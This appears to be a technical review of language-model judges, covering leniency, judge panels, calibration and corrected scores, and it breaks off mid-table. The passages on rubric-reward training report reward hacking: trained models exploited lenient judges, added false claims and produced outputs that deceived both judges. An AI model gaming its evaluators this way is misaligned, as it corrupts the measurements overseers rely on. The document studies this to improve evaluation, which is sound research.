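Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers often reward a model for meeting a rubric. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. In some runs, two judges rated each response, and the researchers set aside any whose ratings differed widely.

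Four such runs produced 25,600 responses, and the researchers set aside 25.35% of them. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of these cases. One rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

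Without human labels, the count shows only that GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient of the two. Training compares responses to the same question, so a judge that raises every score by the same amount does not affect the result. A lenient judge does harm when it favours responses with particular faults or gives almost every response the top score. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 samples, leaving the model little to learn from.

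The choice of judge affected the trained model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, models trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges scored almost the same (33.9% and 33.8%) when GPT-4o-mini graded them. When an unrelated model graded the same responses, the scores were 30.8% and 33.2%. The model trained with the more lenient judge, GPT-4o-mini, had apparently learned some habits that mainly raised its scores from that judge.

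Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek gave 30.7%, below DeepSeek alone. Leaving out responses on which they disagreed raised this to 34.7%, and a version that also weighted GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek by their confidence reached 36.4%. On a smaller test set, dropping 5% of the responses helped, but dropping 2% or 9% gave worse results than dropping none. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in individual training runs played a part.

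### Larger training runs

The best evidence from larger models comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on rubric rewards. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three of a set of stronger models.

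With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The medical result was similar for all three sizes of trained model. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of error, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

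A stricter judge would not have fixed every problem. When the reference models applied the rubric, they preferred the medical responses of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for what they included, and the trained model wrote longer responses with more false claims. These results come from one run per setting, and the reference judges are themselves language models that may miss some of the same errors.

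Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters using scores from language-model judges as the reward. When the judge did not reason before scoring, the reward rose during training while a stronger judge's scores fell. When the judge did reason, the stronger judge also gave high scores, but the models had earned them with outputs that deceived both judges.

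None of this evidence comes from models as large as the leading companies' models. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. A larger model might solve more problems, leaving fewer wrong answers for a judge to reward, but its wrong answers might also be more convincing.

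## Prompts, panels and specially trained judges as remedies

Because training can multiply a judge's lenient errors, developers look for ways to make judges reject more wrong answers. Supplying a reference answer mainly improves sensitivity, as did having the arithmetic judge produce its own solution before grading. Most of the prompts and voting rules below mainly move the threshold, so they reduce lenient errors but add harsh ones.

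### Instructions and worked examples

Longer instructions tend to make judges stricter. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, lenient errors made up 81.3% of all errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy stayed about the same. The judges graded the same answers with every prompt, so the drop suggests a higher threshold for accepting an answer, as with the stricter rubric in *QEDBENCH*.

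*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model from educational testing and similarly found that detailed instructions made judges' scores more consistent across prompts but barely helped the judges tell better answers from worse ones.

Wording has the most effect on borderline cases, as we would expect if it moves a threshold. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* relaxed the rubric and found that Gemini Flash changed 50% of its verdicts on ambiguous items and 30% on clear ones.

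Worked examples also shift the threshold, but not always in the same direction. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots questions that tested their respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two experts labelled the responses, and four models judged 3,356 that were clearly aligned or misaligned with the Declaration. Accepting a response means calling it aligned. The table compares the same instructions with and without four examples, and its error rates, d′ and c come from the published counts.

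| Judge | Examples | Misaligned responses accepted | Aligned responses rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 10.2% | 11.2% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | four | 11.7% | 9.5% | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none | 20.9% | 6.8% | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | four | 23.5% | 6.0% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 18.0% | 8.6% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | four | 18.8% | 6.4% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
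| Fanar | none | 74.3% | 0.9% | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| Fanar | four | 54.8% | 2.7% | 1.8 | −1.0 |

The examples made Fanar, a Qatari model, much stricter and the other three judges slightly more lenient, but d′ changed little. Agreement with the experts rose for three judges and fell slightly for Grok. Fanar's figures cover only about two-thirds of the responses, because its safety filter blocked the rest.

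The judges also graded 711 responses that the experts had called partially aligned. Without examples, Fanar accepted 91% of these and GPT-4o-mini accepted 38%. With examples, Fanar accepted 76% and GPT-4o-mini accepted 41%. The order of the four judges from strictest to most lenient did not change, so the choice of model mattered more than the examples.

Sometimes a judge needs to become more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that check reasoning for mistakes. Showing them an earlier episode of finding and repairing an error made them flag fewer errors. The share of real errors they caught fell by up to 1.6 percentage points, but their false alarm rate fell several times as much. Their sensitivity showed no detectable gain. The shift still helped because the models had been too strict, and in 41 of the 50 false alarms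 that the researchers examined, the model was wrong to flag an error.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Prompts and procedures designed for one kind of error can improve sensitivity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI-written clinical notes that leave out important facts. It compared three methods on a constructed benchmark and on notes from real use: a judge that scores the whole note, a pipeline that rejects a note if any critical fact is missing, and a prompt evolved for the task. The values of d′ and c come from the published rates.

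| Method | Notes | Notes with omissions accepted | Clean notes rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note judge | benchmark | 91.7% | 6.5% | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | benchmark | 75.4% | 2.7% | 1.2 | −1.3 |
| Evolved prompt | benchmark | 63.1% | 6.2% | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Whole-note judge | real | 70.1% | 9.8% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | real | 48.3% | 22.4% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
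| Evolved prompt | real | 14.9% | 44.2% | 1.2 | +0.4 |

On the benchmark, both alternatives were much better than the whole-note judge at telling faulty notes from clean ones. On real notes, the pipeline was no better at this than the whole-note judge, and it caught more omissions only because it rejected more notes, both faulty and clean. The evolved prompt may still have been better, but with only 87 faulty notes the difference could be chance.

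The evolved prompt also went from lenient to strict, although the researchers had not changed its cut-off. It rejected 6% of clean notes on the benchmark but 44% outside it. Some of those rejections may be correct, since "clean" meant only that the researchers' search had found no omission.

### Debiasing prompts and grading scales

Soumik (2026) compared nine strategies on five judges that chose the better of two answers. (The paper shares its title, *Judging the Judges*, with the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues.) The most successful strategy combined a scoring rubric with step-by-step reasoning, ran the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts conflicted. On 400 pairs with human preferences, it raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and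 GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance.

A judge that became equally strict towards both answers would still choose the same winner, so these gains suggest that the judge got better at telling which answer is better. Some of the gains may come from the extra ties, because "tie" was also a possible human label. But comparing two answers can't measure leniency, since a judge can pick the better of two wrong answers without accepting either.

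The study does point to formatting as a possible source of lenient errors. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges preferred the one with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. If judges have the same preference when they grade one answer at a time, formatting could help a wrong answer pass.

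The grading scale also affects how closely models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the models' average scores agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied by task. Their measure of agreement falls both when models score everything too high and when they rank the items differently from people, so a better result on one scale could reflect less leniency, better discrimination or both.

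### Why a majority of lenient judges is still lenient

Voting removes errors that only a few judges make. If most judges accept the same wrong answer, the majority accepts it too. Independent errors would make matters worse. Suppose each judge accepts 75% of wrong answers, like the lenient judge from earlier, and their errors are unrelated. A majority of three accepts a wrong answer with probability

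0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

With 14 such judges and a rule that at least eight must accept, the figure is 96%. A majority vote pushes each acceptance rate further from 50%, so a panel of judges that each accept most wrong answers is even more lenient than one of them alone.

Jain and colleagues tried this rule on the programming feedback with 14 real judges. The majority rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback and accepted the other 81% or so. That acceptance rate is lower than 96% only because the judges tended to miss the same items, which made the panel behave more like a single judge.

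They then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its d′ is about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for a typical single judge, so it was only slightly better at telling valid from invalid feedback. If the judges' errors had been independent, the veto would have rejected about 48% of the invalid feedback and almost none of the valid feedback.

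The veto did much better at estimating scores. For each of the six models with human labels, Jain and colleagues compared the share of feedback that the panel passed with the share that the experts passed. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points with the veto, 4.8 with the majority and 17.6 with the worst single judge. Before they repaired unusable verdicts, the majority's largest gap was 14.8 points, because a missing verdict counted against the feedback under the majority rule, though not under the veto.

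The gap is small mostly because the veto's errors cancel out. With 92.5% valid feedback, its lenient errors add about 5.2 points to the score and its harsh errors remove about 4.2. On a set with 50% valid feedback, the same error rates would inflate the score by 32 points. Jain and colleagues also chose the number four using the same human labels, so the gap on new data would probably be larger than 2.8 points.

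### Requiring every judge to pass a proof

A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every judge does. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested this rule on 1,000 human-graded competition proofs from the dataset by Luong and colleagues. Three inexpensive open models used a reference solution to score each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 as the pass mark. Human graders had passed 341 of the proofs. The error rates below are calculated from the published results.

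| Judge or rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 11.1% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.8% | 4.7% | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Majority of the three | 16.2% | 8.8% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| All three must pass | 6.8% | 22.3% | 2.2 | +0.4 |

The unanimous rule made 45 lenient errors and 76 harsh ones, while the majority rule made about 107 and 30. All five rows have nearly the same d′, so the unanimous rule changed the threshold and not the sensitivity. The unanimous rule agreed with the human graders slightly more often than the majority rule (87.9% against 86.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

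On 600 proofs kept aside for testing, the unanimous rule tied with the majority vote, although Grayzel had predicted it would win outright. It again accepted fewer wrong proofs. On the 435 proofs from Ma and colleagues, it accepted only 2% of wrong proofs but rejected 41% of correct ones. The majority vote was already strict on that set, accepting 6% of wrong proofs and rejecting 18% of correct ones, so requiring unanimity made the imbalance worse.

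Requiring a single model to accept an answer several times can also help. When GPT-OSS-120B graded 200 proofs three times each and a proof had to pass all three times, agreement rose from 85.1% to 88.8%. This rule rejects proofs that pass in only some runs. But since 71.5% of the proofs were wrong, a stricter threshold would tend to improve agreement anyway.

To check disputed grades, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the 121 proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 15 of 25 proofs that only the panel had passed, and on 7 of 15 that only the human had passed. The human grader may therefore have wrongly failed some of the proofs that the panel passed, but GPT-5.5 is also a language-model judge and may be lenient for the same reasons as the panel.

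The scoring scale probably explains more of the lenient errors. In 32 of the 45, the human grade was 4 or 5. The judges could not give those grades, so they had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counted as a pass.

### How much evidence a panel adds

All three proof judges accepted 45 of the wrong proofs in the set. If their errors had been independent, they would all have accepted only about three. The missing grades of 4 and 5 explain part of this difference, but judges also share errors on tasks where the scale has no such gap.

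In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer. They express the result as an effective number of judges, meaning how many fully independent judges would give an equally steady average:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

The errors of six frontier models had an average correlation of 0.44, so a panel of all six was worth about 1.9 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help, because errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as three independent judges would have.

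Adding five small open models lowered the average correlation to 0.19 and raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8. The small models were much less accurate than the frontier judges, at about 66% compared with 89%, but they made different mistakes, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% despite being worth only 1.4 independent judges, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than independence.

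The effective number describes how much random error averages out. It doesn't measure a bias the judges share, which remains however many of them vote. The test also compared answers with each other, so it can't show directly how shared errors affect leniency.

Repeated votes from one model usually add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of paired answers was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting could hardly have made this judge reliable, since it was wrong more often than right, but the larger MiniMax models also made strongly correlated errors across repeated votes (0.66 to 0.71).

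Sun and colleagues found that, on computer-use runs, a majority vote of three top judges was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in their pool was right, but this is weak evidence of the pool's ability because a judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would together reach 100%.

Some companies deliberately choose a lenient panel. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated checks at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Real failures there are rare. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones produces about 100 false alarms, far more than staff would want to review. MagicSchool's panels therefore accept an output as soon as one judge passes it. Because one mistaken judge can let a bad output through, the company also tests its judges on severe failures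 that they should always catch.

### OS-Shepherd, a judge trained on false successes

Developers can also train a judge to be less lenient. Sun and colleagues trained two such judges, the OS-Shepherd models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, to assess computer-use agents. Labelling the training data by hand would have taken too long, since the 1,019 runs in their test set had already taken about 800 hours to label.

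OS-Shepherd-100K is a corpus of about 96,600 training examples from 70,000 runs, each example with a judge's written reasoning. Strong models judged a large collection of runs, producing 321,631 verdicts. A run entered the corpus only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. This filter removes disputed labels, but it can't remove a failed run that all the judges took for a success.

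Sun and colleagues first trained the models to imitate the written judgments, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 examples, mostly failed runs that looked successful. They chose cases that the model judged wrongly by default but sometimes got right when it answered repeatedly. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and a wrong one in the proper format earned 0.1.

The table compares each model with the Qwen3.5 model it started from, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

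| Model | Test set | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before | full | 40.1% | 1.1% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 9B, after | full | 14.0% | 13.4% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 9B, before | hard | 85.9% | 2.3% | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| 9B, after | hard | 42.4% | 33.7% | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 35B, before | full | 25.5% | 7.6% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| 35B, after | full | 13.8% | 15.0% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
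| 35B, before | hard | 63.1% | 16.3% | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 35B, after | hard | 39.9% | 31.4% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Training removed nearly all of the bias towards acceptance. The 9B model's accuracy on the full set rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, but d′ did not improve, so the gain seems to come from a better-placed threshold. The apparent fall in d′ may not be real, because the untrained model rejected only about five successful runs, and a few more would have changed its d′ a lot. Sun and colleagues credit the imitation stage with most of the gain in accuracy. They say the reinforcement learning stage changed where the model errs without changing how often.

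A stricter prompt might have achieved some of the same effect with less effort. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly asking judges to verify that the task is complete, but they leave testing this to future work.

The main advantage of OS-Shepherd is its price. Judging the full test set costs $1.36 with its 9B model, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5 and $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. A modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68, $2,300 and $4,000 respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 is still the better judge, especially at catching failures among the hard runs. These tests used finished runs, so they don't show how accurate OS-Shepherd would be when judging an agent that was training on its verdicts.

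The lower leniency carried over to three benchmarks not used in training. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most runs succeed, the 9B model caught far more failures than any general-purpose Qwen judge and agreed with the benchmarks' own checking programs more often than any other company's open model did. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained model was so lenient that rejecting every run would have been more accurate, while the trained model performed about as well as the frontier judges. Sun and colleagues report that the average of the model's accuracy on successes and on failures stayed roughly flat, because it caught more failures but recognized slightly fewer successes, so training mainly moved the threshold for accepting a run on these unfamiliar tasks too.

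## Checking a judge with known errors and correcting its scores

Better prompts, panels and training mostly replace lenient errors with harsh ones, so every judge still makes some of both. A team can measure both error rates on answers that people have graded, then use them to correct the judge's scores.

### Building a calibration set

A calibration set consists of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Random sampling is simple, but it yields few wrong answers when the models do well. If 7.5% of answers are wrong, as in the programming-feedback study, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 wrong ones.

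The false-acceptance rate depends on the wrong answers alone. If a judge rejects 25% of them, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ number of wrong answers)

If a judge rejects a quarter of wrong answers, the standard error of its measured rejection rate is about 10 percentage points with 20 wrong answers and about 4 with 100. The 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47% for 5 rejections out of 20, and from 18% to 34% for 25 out of 100. If 92.5% of answers are correct, people would have to grade about 1,330 random answers to find 100 wrong ones.

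A calibration set can contain a larger share of wrong answers than the real test does, because one error rate is calculated only over wrong answers and the other only over right ones. But the extra wrong answers can't come from the judge's rejections, which contain no lenient errors. Taking them from a weaker model is also risky. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions, and the judges caught fewer errors as the answering model got stronger. A set built from a weak model's mistakes would therefore make a judge look stricter than it is on a strong model. The safest source is the model under test, with people grading its answers until they have found enough wrong ones.

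Some reliability statistics need no human labels, but they can't detect leniency. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed one that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The judge was clearly lenient, but the statistic mostly reflected how much the answers varied.

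### Planting faults

Researchers can also produce wrong answers by putting faults into correct ones, so they know which answers are wrong without grading them. Zhu built 210 short science answers this way, each with a ten-point checklist. In place of a missing point, an answer often had a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

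The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. If the roughly 800 verdicts behind it were independent, the interval would extend only about 2 points either side, but many of them concerned the same question, and the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from 5 of the 130 checklist items. A hundred wrong answers therefore provide much less information if they come from ten questions than if they come from a hundred, and Zhu recommends intervals that allow for this.

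Different types of fault reveal different weaknesses in a judge. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both judges and human readers had more trouble detecting a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact. Answers with no content, such as single symbols and generic openings, are also worth including. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Llama 3 70B accepted such answers as correct 80.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. Reporting a separate rate for each type of fault shows which ones the judge often misses, which an overall rate could hide.

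Planting known errors can go wrong. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a language model write wrong answers in Turkish and asked three judges to tell them from correct ones. One judge, GLM-5.2, had a selection accuracy of about 64%, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500 but disappeared when a different model wrote the wrong answers, so this judge seemed to have trouble with answers from one particular model.

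A setting meant for the judges' one-word verdicts had cut the wrong answers off after about two words. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers. Of these, 81% were the start of a phrase such as "of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the setting fixed, GLM-5.2's accuracy on new items rose to 100%.

Flaws in the deliberately wrong answers can distort a leniency estimate in either direction. If one of them is actually a copy of the correct answer, a judge is right to accept it, but the label counts this as a lenient error. A two-word fragment is easy to reject, so it makes the judge look stricter.

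Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before computing anything. That is enough to catch a fault that affects 30% of items, but reading 20 would miss a fault that affects 10% of items about one time in eight. If a program plants the errors, it can compare each altered answer with the original. In Ballı's test on 50 sentences, this comparison caught all 20 cases in which the program had changed nothing, but it can't show that a change made the answer wrong.

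*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used simple programs to cut sentences, change numbers and remove names. These edits are easy to check, but KC notes that they don't cover subtle errors. Writing subtle faults takes trial and error. An earlier version of Zhu's test was so easy that the judges made almost no mistakes. Planted faults can therefore reveal a weakness, but the share that a judge accepts may be far from its false-acceptance rate on a model's natural mistakes. A correction should use only the rate on natural mistakes.

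### The corrected score

The formula for a judge's pass rate, introduced with the inflation of scores, can be rearranged to give the true score. Grouping the terms that contain the base rate gives

judge's pass rate = false-acceptance rate + base rate × (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

and solving for the base rate gives

corrected score = (judge's pass rate − false-acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

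Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the lenient judge, with a pass rate of 94.4% and error rates of 75% and 4%, it gives

(0.944 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75 − 0.04) = 0.194 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.925

which is the true score, apart from rounding.

The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the numerator by 4.8, so a pass rate that is 1 point too high makes the corrected score almost 5 points too high. If either error rate is wrong, the effect on the corrected score also depends on the true score. The table shows the approximate change in the corrected score, in points, when one input is 1 point too high.

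| Input that is 1 point too high | True score 92.5% | True score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| False-acceptance rate | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| False-rejection rate | +4.4 | +2.4 |

When most answers are correct, the correction depends heavily on the false-rejection rate and hardly at all on the false-acceptance rate, even though false acceptances make the judge lenient. The false-rejection rate applies to the 92.5% of answers that are correct. A team that measured it as 5% instead of 4% would report a score of about 97%.

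The formula can also give impossible results. If the lenient judge passed 97% of a model's answers, the corrected score would be 105%. Sampling error can cause this, but so can error rates that don't apply to the model.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also has the largest denominator in the correction, which then amplifies errors the least.

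### The confidence interval

A corrected score is uncertain because both the test and the calibration set are samples. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues combine the two sources of uncertainty. Let p be the judge's pass rate on n test answers, s the corrected score, a the false-acceptance rate measured on m₀ wrong answers, and r the false-rejection rate measured on m₁ correct ones. The standard error of the corrected score is

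√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + s² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] ÷ (1 − a − r)

The three terms cover the pass rate, the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected score. Before calculating it, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the pass rate. This makes the interval more reliable for small samples. They also shift its centre slightly and cut it off at 0% and 100%.

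Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so n can be large, but the other two terms shrink only when people grade more answers. The next table assumes 10,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers. The last column shows what people could achieve by grading 200 random answers without a judge. The even-handed judge has error rates of 10%.

| Judge | True score | Error in the raw score (points) | Standard error, corrected score | Standard error, people alone |
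|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 92.5% | +1.9 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| Lenient | 50% | +35.5 | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| Even-handed | 92.5% | −8.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Even-handed | 50% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the lenient judge's raw score is off by only 1.9 points because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. The corrected score would typically be off by several times as much. In the second row, the correction removes a very large bias, but 200 human grades alone would give a far more precise estimate.

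Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge beats people who grade the same number of answers. If a judge's two error rates are equal, each must be below about 15%. Even then, the judge has an advantage only when the true score is in a middle range, which for the even-handed judge is about 17% to 83%. The lenient judge never has an advantage. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

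The standard error also depends on the split between wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest grading about ten of each first, then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's pass rate and the ratio of its error rates. For the lenient judge at a true score of 92.5%, the standard error is lowest, at 7.3 points, with about 30 wrong answers and 170 correct ones. A calibration set for correcting a high score therefore needs mostly correct answers, while one for detecting leniency needs many wrong ones.

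Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the average human grade on a random sample. It adjusts that average by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the ungraded and the graded answers. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a poor judge does little harm. With 200 human grades, unlimited verdicts from the lenient judge at 92.5% would add about as much precision as 12 more human grades. Unlimited verdicts from the even-handed judge at 50% would add about as much as 350 more.

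### Estimating models and judges together

The corrected score uses one judge at a time, but Jain and colleagues fitted all 14 of their judges and all 14 models under review together. For each pair of judge and model, they used the same pass-rate formula, with the model's true score as the base rate and the judge's own two error rates.

The 42 unknowns are a true score for each of the 14 models and two rates for each of the 14 judges. Every judge graded every model, which gives 196 observed pass rates.

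Pass rates alone can't determine the models' accuracies or the judges' error rates, even when there are more pass rates than unknowns. Suppose one model is correct 90% of the time and another 95%. The lenient judge passes about 94% and 95% of their answers, but a perfect judge would give the same pass rates to models that were correct 94% and 95% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help, because we can still shift or stretch all the models' assumed accuracies and adjust the judges' error rates to match without changing any pass rate.

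Human labels for some of the models resolve this. Jain and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduced the 196 pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human results. The penalty weighted true negative rates ten times as heavily as true positive rates. To score a new model, they have all the judges grade its answers and run the search again, without new human labels.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on the six models with human labels, using some for calibration and predicting the scores of the rest. With no labelled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one, the method matched the best voting rule, and with five, this error fell to 1.2 points. Unusable verdicts made almost no difference.

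The maximum error of 1.2 is less impressive than it sounds. Calibrating on five models left only one to predict, so the maximum was the error on that one model, averaged over the six possible choices of which model to leave out. It isn't directly comparable with the minority veto's 2.8 points, which was the largest of six errors.

The human-labelled scores were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other five, without using a judge, would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but this result is based on six predictions and on labels that took people hundreds of hours to produce.

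### Setting bounds on the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each of the judge's two error rates instead of a single figure. It then finds the true score and the error rates within those ranges that make the human and judge labels most likely. The ranges keep a small, unrepresentative calibration set from producing an implausible estimate.

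In principle, a team could set the bounds from outside knowledge of the judge and would need only a rough idea of its error rates. In the experiments, however, Shen and colleagues calculated them from the same small set of human labels as the rest of the estimate, using 75% credible intervals. Such an interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate if all rates were equally plausible beforehand. For a judge that rejected 5 of 20 wrong answers, the interval for its rejection rate runs from about 17% to 38%, and it narrows with more labels.

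Shen and colleagues estimated how often a classifier mislabelled toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe responses. Adding the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them, so a typical error shrank by about 5% in the best case. A version that grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and 30% on the responses. The gains were largest with few human labels.

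If the bounds on an error rate exclude its true value, the result is biased, and grading more answers with the judge doesn't remove that bias. Here too, a high score depends mostly on the false-rejection rate. When 92.5% of answers are correct, a mistake about that rate shifts the result about 12 times as much as an equal mistake about the false-acceptance rate.

### Do error rates stay the same from model to model?

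Shen and colleagues label some answers from the model they are assessing. The regression and many uses of the corrected score avoid this labeling by reusing the judge's error rates from models that people have already graded. This works only if the judge makes each kind of error as often on the new model as it did on the earlier ones.

Lee and colleagues show that the corrected score stays accurate if the share of correct answers changes but the judge's error rates do not, whereas basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Their simulation changes only that share. In practice, the share usually changes because the model or the questions have changed, and either can also change the judge's error rates.

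Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges accepted a larger share of the correct answers to easy questions than to hard ones, and missed a larger share of the errors made by strong models than by weaker ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports similar results for judges that check individual steps in solutions to hard maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's.

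A team that calibrates a judge on older, weaker models will therefore tend to overstate the scores of newer ones. If the lenient judge accepted 85% of a new model's wrong answers instead of 75%, the corrected score would be 96.1% even though the true score was 92.5%.

Comparisons between models are especially unreliable. When the judge has the same error rates on two models, the corrected difference between their scores is the raw difference divided by J. The correction can enlarge this difference but never reverse it, so if the judge favours the wrong model, the correction increases that model's apparent lead.

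In one example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
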